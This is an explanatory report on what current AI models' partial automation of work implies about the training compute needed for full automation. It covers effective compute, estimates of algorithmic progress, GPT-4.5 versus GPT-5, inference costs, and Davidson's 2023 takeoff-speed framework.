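# What partial automation by current AI models implies about the compute needed for full automation

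## Compute requirements, automated shares and the remaining gap

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text, code and worked tasks. People use them to write, analyse, program and do research. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations by a computer, used to train it. For today's leading models, that total is roughly between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

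Models of this size already do some of the work that employers pay people to do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions an AI-run translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and AI systems that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches. But these programming tasks are far from covering all the thinking done in offices, hospitals and workshops. If 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP is enough to automate part of that work, the remaining question is how much more compute it would take to automate all of it.

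Forecasters have used compute to predict AI progress for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who reasoned from the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, by 2010; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. These forecasts had a distant target and no earlier milestones, so forecasters could learn little about the target from partly capable AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added a milestone, the compute at which AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks.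 With such a milestone, forecasters can use what current models can and can't do as evidence about how much more compute full automation would need.

### Effective compute and the requirement

Compute figures differ by such large factors that they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOM is a factor of 10,000, and 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP are 2 OOM apart.

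Raw FLOP are a poor measure of progress over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Davidson gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 methods being worth ten with 2020 methods. A 2025 run of 10^26 FLOP would then be 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms and 10^26 in 2025 terms. Two forecasters who choose different base years can therefore publish requirements several OOM apart without disagreeing. "Algorithms" is a loose label here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that much of the gain, perhaps most, comes from better training data.

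The full-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. For a given base year, this number stays fixed as algorithms improve, while the physical FLOP needed falls. The concept assumes, as Davidson states openly, that some amount of compute would have been enough even with 2020 methods. His framework doesn't treat data or practice environments separately, so a requirement in FLOP would be misleading if either turned out to be the scarce input. The requirement also covers only training. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by using more compute while it runs, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so a somewhat smaller model run for longer might do some of the same work.

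### What counts as automated

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. For example, when a plumber fixes a leak under a sink, working out which joint is leaking is a cognitive task, while tightening it is a physical one.

The automated share of a job is the share of its economic value that comes from tasks AI can do. Suppose 40% of the value of a bookkeeper's work at a small building firm comes from entering invoices and matching them to bank statements, 25% from chasing missing receipts, 20% from preparing tax returns, and 15% from deciding with the owner whether the firm can afford another van. If AI can do only the invoice work, the automated share of her job is 40%, even if she handles two hundred invoices for every conversation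 about a van. For the whole economy, Davidson weights each task by its value in 2020. He concedes that the result is hard to measure and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing.

"Readily" means that using AI for the task is profitable and that the firm could make the necessary workflow changes within a year if it prioritised them. Even if a model reads clean invoices flawlessly, the task fails this test when a firm's invoices are crumpled paper and checking every entry costs more than the typing it saves. If a scanning app and a month of reorganisation would fix that and save money, the task passes, even if the firm never makes the change. The automated share can therefore be well below what AI does in demonstrations and well above what firms have adopted.

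In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson points out that jobs are hard to automate partially because their tasks depend on each other and everything around them is set up for one person with the full context. Businesses normally take decades to reorganise around a new technology. If they have only a year, the AI that can readily take over a fifth of the work may need to be nearly as capable as the AI that can do everything. That would narrow the 20-to-100% gap, the ratio in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

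A close variant, "readily automate", also requires enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task. Chip supply is rarely the constraint in Davidson's simulations, and the two terms are interchangeable for rough purposes.

### From a gap to a date

The remaining gap is the distance, in OOM, between the best models now and the full-automation requirement. Two relations connect it to everything else:

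- Full-automation requirement = effective compute of today's best models × remaining gap, with the gap written as a plain factor (3 OOM is × 1,000).
- Years to cross a gap = gap in OOM ÷ OOM gained per year.

The division works for any interval on the scale. Davidson applies it to takeoff length, the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%.

This report uses a working figure of about 1.1 OOM a year for growth in the effective compute of the best models, or 12-fold to 13-fold. Two forecasts arrive at this figure from different inputs. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, multiplies Epoch AI's figures of the time, 4x to 5x a year for training compute and about 3x for algorithmic efficiency, to get about 12x. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas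 Kwa at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, combines slower growth in compute (2.6x) with faster algorithmic progress (5x) to get 13x. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5x for better hardware, 2.5x for higher spending and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then round down to 10x, which they place at the lower end of published estimates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also gives about 10x.

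The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these calculations lean on the same compute data from Epoch AI.

Suppose the best model in 2026, the base year, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the remaining gap is 3 OOM. Full automation then requires 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP, and at 1.1 OOM a year, closing the gap takes about 2.7 years. Effective FLOP include gains from better algorithms, so the training run itself would need fewer physical operations. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the run would use about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, some 47 times as much as today's, with algorithms 21 times as efficient. With METR's split of 2.6x for compute and 5x for algorithms, the gap would close at almost the same date, but the run would be only 13 times as large as today's and would cost much less.

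The compute half of the 1.1 figure could be somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 edition) puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5x a year since 2020. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at only 2.5x a year, so training runs can keep up the faster pace only by using a larger share of the world's chips or by running longer, and both have limits. In METR's note, compute growth slows after 2029.

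The rate of algorithmic progress is far less certain. An Epoch AI post on software progress puts it at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though its author says his guess might change from day to day. With compute growing 5x a year, the central guess would mean combined growth of 1.7 OOM a year, and the interval would mean 1.0 to 2.4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x. That range measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance, and part of the reduction may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation does little to advance the best models, which is the only kind of progress that closes the remaining gap.

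Treating the two halves as separate multipliers raises another problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations one at a time in small training runs explained less than a factor of ten, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that improve efficiency more in larger runs. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from small experiments. If they are right, though, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and both halves of the 1.1 would shrink.

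AI's contribution to AI research could have the opposite effect, raising the yearly gain as the gap closes. A gain of 1.1 OOM a year is a reasonable, slightly cautious figure for the next few years, but it is less reliable for a gap that would take a decade to cross.

### Three unknowns

No one can measure the remaining gap directly. Estimating it requires the share of work AI can readily do now, the automation slope (how much that share rises with each tenfold increase in effective compute), and a judgment about how hard the last tasks are to automate.

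Invented numbers show how much the estimate depends on each assumption. If AI can readily do 10% of cognitive tasks today and every OOM adds 15 percentage points, the remaining 90 points take 6 OOM, or about five and a half years at the working rate. Starting from 25% instead reduces this to 5 OOM, or four and a half years. Starting from 10% but doubling the slope to 30 points per OOM reduces it to 3 OOM, or under three years. If the original numbers hold but the final tenth of the work requires an extra 3 OOM, the gap grows to 9 OOM and the wait to more than eight years.

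Real estimates are about this imprecise. For AI research and development, a much narrower field than all cognitive work, METR's note puts the automated share in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, and describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses". Its range for the slope implies that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, or 0.7 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. According to the note, the two main uncertainties behind any forecast are the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks, and the measurement of algorithmic progress.

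Forecasters make different kinds of assumptions about the last tasks to be automated. METR's note uses an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Near the top of that curve, each tenfold cut in the work left to humans requires another 1.5 to 4.2 OOM, using the note's range for the slope. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also models the automated share of AI research as approaching 100% without reaching it. Taken literally, such curves imply that full automation requires infinite compute, so forecasters have to use a target such as 99%. By contrast, the economic model in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* assumes that any task can be automated once enough compute and innovation have accumulated. These are all modelling choices, since nobody has yet observed AI taking over the last few percent of a large and varied body of cognitive work.

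Evidence about how much current AI can automate affects estimates of both the arrival date of full automation and the length of takeoff, because both depend on the curve linking effective compute to the automated share. Suppose AI does more at 10^26 FLOP than forecasters expected. The whole curve may sit at lower compute than they thought, in which case the requirement for full automation is smaller and full automation comes sooner. Takeoff is probably shorter too, since, as Davidson notes, the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation cannot exceed the gap between today's models and the requirement, as long as today's models are still short of 20%. Alternatively, the curve may be flatter than they thought, with easy tasks automated earlier but the hardest tasks requiring as much compute as before. Then AI reaches 20% sooner while the requirement stays the same, so takeoff is longer, though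 full automation still arrives a little earlier because partly automated research speeds up AI progress. The finding fits both curves, so a forecaster who changes the arrival date because of it also has to decide which curve has become more likely.

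## What training-compute figures measure: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

To place today's models on that curve, a forecaster needs their effective compute, because raw training compute can rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 about half a year apart in 2025. GPT-5 is better at coding, search and many other useful tasks, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI made this judgement from outside the company, and OpenAI has published neither figure. If it's right, ranking the two models by raw FLOP would put GPT-5 further from full automation than GPT-4.5.

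### How a smaller run produced a better model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in a vast collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it further to do the work people want from it. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores.

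Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

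OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to work through all the practice problems. It also requires many trial experiments and well-designed tasks. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, so OpenAI had little time for this. Epoch AI therefore expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a pace that could last only about a year before post-training became a large part of the total.

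Some of GPT-5's advantage comes from computation that training-compute figures don't include. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long written reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning takes compute every time someone uses the model.

A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a 2025 reasoning model, from GPT-4.5.

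The usual figure also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. This spending was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

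### Estimates for particular models

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Training hardware and duration; low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost; low precision |
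| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models; speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements; high precision |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Largest known run |

The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. Epoch AI says elsewhere that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, so GPT-5 used roughly 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5, its true figure is well above the 6.4 × 10^25 in the table. Epoch AI inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores, based on how scores relate to compute in other models. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also assumes that models with the same score used the same amount of compute,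 so it underestimates the compute of any model that scored unusually low for the amount it used. Because some of the figures in the table were inferred from scores, they can't be used as independent evidence of how capability rises with compute.

The developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 keep the weights and training details private, and neither they nor Epoch AI appear to have published an estimate of the models' training compute. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, based on available hardware. Nesov thinks this estimate probably describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That would be only 2.6 times Grok 4's figure.

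### Deciding when two models are equally capable

To work out how many FLOP a better algorithm saves, a forecaster needs a way to tell when two models are equally capable. Individual tests work badly over long periods, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper fits these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare even two models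 with no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to continuously updated data and rescales the results.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, Grok 4 scores 2.51 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. GPT-5 leads GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models typically improve in a year.

A single score doesn't show how a model's ability varies between kinds of work. On a coding benchmark, Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts, and they do worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues also say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful tasks. A ten-point gain on the index could therefore come with a large rise in the automated share of programming and a small one in nursing or sales.

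### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Ho and colleagues use the capability scale to estimate algorithmic progress in two steps. First, they look at families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, differences in capability (C) should come from compute alone, and on average C rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Second, they estimate that C at the frontier has risen by 0.297 a year beyond what extra compute explains. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

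GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5. By the same slope, that gain would have required roughly 28 times as much training compute with unchanged algorithms, so effective compute rose about 28-fold while raw compute probably fell. This estimate overstates the improvement in training alone, because it includes everything GPT-5 gains from thinking longer. It also depends heavily on the slope, and slopes from individual Meta model families give estimates from about 16-fold to about 100-fold.

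That sensitivity also affects the yearly rate. The estimate is about 4x a year from the Llama 2 family and about 20x from the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues can't explain why the Llama 3.1 result is so different, and they are more suspicious of it.

MIRI measured its 16x to 60x more directly. Its researcher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracked how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach each score fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement of each score was nearly 60x. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. One reader objected that results this scattered make the method unreliable, and that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B inflated them. Without those two models, the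 weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The researcher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

GPT-5 shows how this kind of calculation can go wrong. It came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. As Epoch AI points out, extending that pace over twelve months gives a 5^12, or 244-million-fold, improvement. The figure is so high because Grok 4 was inefficient for its date.

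The older standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, is 3x a year. It covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind GPT-5. MIRI's figures include post-training but measure catching up rather than progress at the frontier.

The choice matters a great deal after even two years. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and another with the same amount in 2027. In 2025 terms, the second model's effective compute would be:

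| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute of the 2027 model (FLOP) | Gain in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 9 × 10^26 | 0.95 |
| 6x | 36x | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 |
| 16x | 256x | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.4 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 3.6 × 10^29 | 3.6 |

If the remaining gap in 2025 was 3 OOM and compute did not grow, progress at 3x a year would close about a third of it by 2027, and progress at 16x a year would close four fifths. For the frontier, the 6x estimate is a better starting point than 16x, because Ho and colleagues track the most capable models and leave out distilled ones. The error range of the 6x estimate still includes both 3x and 16x.

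More data would narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't settle which older algorithm to compare newer ones with. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by 6.3x in runs of 10^15 FLOP and by 26x in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. They conclude that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on the older algorithm used as the reference. A compute figure given "in 2020 terms" is therefore less precise than it sounds, especially for runs far larger than any attempted in 2020.

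AI Futures Project, whose model forecasts when AI will take over coding, responded to these problems in its second-quarter update for 2026 by making its website show ECI by default instead of effective compute. It argues that effective compute needs a capability measure to define it anyway, and that the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 illustrate the second point, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning contributed to them in very different proportions.

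Even with this change, the model assumes that every OOM of effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so the forecast still depends on a single scale. The update put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, each OOM adds about 14 points and a gap of 3 OOM is 41 points. If it grows by 1.7 OOM a year, each OOM adds about 9 points and the same gap is 26 points. Working in ECI lets a forecaster extrapolate a trend that can be checked against benchmarks, without first deciding how many FLOP a point represents, but someone still has to judge what score would correspond to full automation.

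### What it costs to run the model

Davidson's "readily" requires AI to be profitable for a task, so doing the task once at enormous expense doesn't count. This condition matters more for reasoning models, because a single answer can take a lot of computation. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's graphs of the length of tasks AI can complete leave out the cost of the work. If the hourly cost of AI rises with task length, a model might be able to complete a week's work and still be too expensive to use.

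Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a related argument by Ord. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs, so the benefit adds a cost to every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. He also thinks reinforcement learning by itself yields little improvement for the compute it uses. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised scores on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 20% to 80%.

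In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first. But it doubts the 10,000x figure, which depends on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that better training algorithms can more than double the slope. Its main objection is that the price of any given ability falls quickly, very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (the word fragments that models write) to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about 5x a year.

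Suppose an AI first builds a complicated web application for $50,000, and a contractor would charge $5,000. If the AI's price falls 10x a year, it matches the contractor's after one year; at 5x a year, it takes about 17 months. The task would then join the automated share without anyone training a more capable model. Epoch AI adds that the decline could slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it, because small distilled models do disproportionately well on them and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

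AI can also cost more simply because the task is larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for tracking AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge, because people also cost more when the work takes longer. In a separate reply to Ord, Redwood finds that this share has not risen across successive frontier models when each is tested on tasks of the length it can complete half the time. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that rising costs have not been driving progress on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. In other fields, a forecaster who counts an expensive demonstration as automation could still date automation a year or two too early.

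## Davidson's 2023 estimate of the requirement and the gap

A capability index can rank models without showing how far up the scale full automation lies. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the full study behind the summary cited so far, was the first detailed attempt to place partial and full automation on one scale of effective compute. He based the compute requirement for full automation on estimates derived from the human brain, and estimated the gap between 20% and 100% automation from eight kinds of evidence, most of them weak.

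### From the human brain to 10^36 FLOP

Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and asked how much had gone into "training" it. As Epoch AI explains, that question has no single obvious reading, so she worked with six. On the lifetime reading, the training is what a brain computes from birth to age 32. On the evolution reading, it is everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. For others, she started from an artificial network with the brain's processing power and used measured scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need.

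The brain's speed is commonly estimated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives a lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for this reading was higher, about 10^28, because machines may learn less efficiently than children. Across all six readings, her median for "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, was 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson added 1 OOM because doing every cognitive task is more demanding, which made his median requirement 10^36.

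Models have since passed the low end of this range. GPT-4 used about 20 times the raw lifetime figure. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, or 12 times Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime reading. Grok 4 can't do all cognitive work, so full automation requires more effective compute than that. If algorithms have improved 6x a year instead, this lower bound rises to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP.

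The cut-off is slightly uncertain because Davidson assumed that experts would have two to five years to experiment with a new quantity of compute before designing the decisive run. Developers have had much less time with runs of Grok 4's size, so a requirement just below that size could still be right if they are using the compute badly. A requirement of 10^26, which GPT-4 passed in 2023, is much harder to defend.

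Removing the low values raises the average of those that remain, but a forecaster can easily count this evidence twice. Davidson notes that Cotra had already adjusted her distribution because nobody seemed close to transformative AI when she wrote, so only the failures since then are new evidence. Those failures rule out the fastest 1% of his 10,000 simulations, in which AI could automate everything by about September 2025.

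### Eight considerations

In Davidson's model, the 20-to-100% gap affects takeoff length more than any input except the requirement. He gave each consideration a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement | Upper bound | 5 |
| What AI can already do | Limits how low the 20% point can be | 3 |
| Training horizon | More than 5 OOM | 2, or more if the requirement is large |
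| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOM; best guess 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within a domain | More than 4 OOM; best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOM; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3 OOM; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller than the rest suggest | 4 |

The upper bound follows from the largest training run of the time. In July 2022 that was Google's PaLM, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Davidson was confident that it fell well short of 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap therefore had to be smaller than the distance from PaLM to the requirement, which is 11.5 OOM if the requirement is 10^36 and only 5.5 OOM if it is 10^30. (His summary gives 7.5 OOM for the first case, which doesn't follow from the two figures beside it.)

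Davidson thought that even 10^27 FLOP, 300 times PaLM's compute, would not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. If the 20% point is above 10^27 FLOP and full automation requires 10^36 FLOP, the gap between them is less than 9 orders of magnitude. The argument therefore lowers the upper bound on the gap, although the full report describes current capabilities as a lower bound.

### Extrapolating from 1% of cognitive work

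Davidson used AI's economic value to estimate more precisely how much compute 20% automation would take. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do 1% of their tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. He assumed that 2022 systems could readily add that much. Market estimates suggested that AI's value was doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs were growing by about 1 OOM every two years. Each OOM of compute would then double the automated share. Four doublings would take the share from 1% to 16% and the compute from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, so reaching 20% would take more than that.

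This reasoning uses partial automation to estimate the compute needed for more of it, but the data available in 2022 barely supported that inference. Davidson didn't know how reliable the market estimates were, and they put AI's annual revenue at $10 billion to $100 billion, so 1% was a generous starting point. If the systems of 2022 could add only $50 billion, or 0.1%, the same rule puts the 20% point at about 1.3 × 10^32, more than 3 OOM higher. He also left out software progress, which would raise the result, and the possibility that each OOM adds more value than the last, which would lower it. Starting from 1%, the rule implies that Grok 4 could do a little under 5% of cognitive tasks.

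Davidson also used the extent of automation in 2022 to rule out some combinations of requirement and gap. If the requirement were low and the gap wide, the AI of 2022 should already have been doing a good deal of work. His model sets the distance from 1% to 20% automation at half the gap from 20% to 100%. With a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOM, AI reaches 20% at 10^26 FLOP and 1% at 10^24 FLOP, which PaLM had already passed. His simulations therefore redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOM to 3.3.

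### Evidence for a wide gap

A task's training horizon is the amount of data a model has to process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate in next-word prediction, but might take weeks of work for a task like running a research project. Training involves many such comparisons, so longer horizons need more compute. If a ten-second horizon is enough for 20% of tasks and the hardest tasks need a month, the gap exceeds 5 orders of magnitude (OOM). If the horizons are one second and one year, the gap is 7.5 OOM. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he doubted how useful the concept was and didn't know whether the horizons for early and full automation would differ that much.

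He put more weight on differences between domains. AI does best where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. It may therefore automate a fifth of all work using methods that don't help much with the rest. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a precedent: machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in farming, using methods that could never have automated all of them.

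To estimate the gap, Davidson used a forecast of how language models' benchmark scores would rise with compute. In the forecast, the first benchmark passed 90% with about 4 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) less compute than the last. He cut this to 3 OOM to allow for more efficient training, then added 2 OOM because real jobs vary more than language tests do.

A comparison between two older systems suggested the gap could be wider. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and GPT-1, an early language model, were similar in size. Training AlphaStar by reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, while GPT-1 took about 10^19. If AI can only learn some jobs the way AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, that could add another 4 OOM, which is why Davidson considered a gap of 8 OOM plausible. A gap that large now looks less likely for programming and mathematics, where developers use reinforcement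 learning to improve an existing language model with much less compute. It could still apply to work that no program can score.

Davidson also estimated the gap from progress within a single domain, language. GPT-3 used roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute than GPT-2. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of language-based tasks would need two more increases of that size, or about 5 OOM, to do all of them. He lowered this estimate to 4 OOM because training methods had improved.

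Go gave a smaller figure that was tied more firmly to human ability. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the world's best player, and each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points. So 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOM, would cross the human range. But Go is only one of the thousands of activities that full automation would have to cover. Davidson treated 4 OOM as a soft lower limit and guessed 5.

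### Evidence for a narrow gap

A comparison of human and chimpanzee brains suggests that a modest increase in size can make a large difference to ability. Human brains have about three times as many connections between neurons. Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software", which makes the step from chimpanzee to human equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in model size. He assumed that training data grows in proportion to model size, so this step would take about 100 times as much training compute, or 2 OOM more. The gap might be that small if chimpanzees, even bred for the purpose, could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks.

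The estimate depends heavily on which animal it starts from. A rat gives 4 to 6 OOM, assuming evolution could have produced a rat able to do a fifth of human cognitive work. Davidson found the chimpanzee a more plausible starting point.

Davidson made a similar calculation from differences between people. Studies of brain volume and IQ suggested that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase amounts to 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thought this would take a worker from being able to do less than 20% of tasks to being able to do nearly all of them. A model ten times as large takes 100 times the compute to train, so the gap is again 2 OOM. A narrower IQ range and a comparison based on how much people learn in a lifetime reduce it to 0.5 OOM.

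Davidson called the IQ extrapolation heroic. It assumes that ability lies on a single scale, which isn't true of AI. A pocket calculator can multiply two seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do, but it can't do the other tasks in a job. Davidson raised both brain-based estimates for this reason, and the adjustment matters more than the arithmetic before it. Today's models are like the calculator in this respect, because they can write software but can't take over most jobs.

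### The toy model of 100 subtasks

Davidson's last argument for a narrow gap was that it is difficult to hand AI only part of a job. He illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose all work consists of 100 basic subtasks, and each higher-level task, such as preparing and giving a presentation, draws on 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one at a time, in random order. Because splitting a task between a person and an AI is awkward, firms can automate part of it only once AI can do 80 of its 90 subtasks.

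If the higher-level tasks cover every possible set of 90, counting the combinations gives these shares:

| Subtasks AI can do | Tasks that firms can partly automate | Tasks that AI can do completely |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Under 1% | None |
| 88 | 34% | None |
| 89 | 71% | None |
| 90 | 100% | Practically none |
| 98 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

AI can master 85 subtasks with almost no effect on the economy. Mastering the next five makes partial automation possible nearly everywhere, and over the last two, the share of tasks that AI does completely rises from less than 1% to 100%. If each subtask takes the same extra amount of compute, nearly everything that firms would notice happens in the final 15% of the increase in compute. In that case, even modest partial automation would be a sign that full automation was close.

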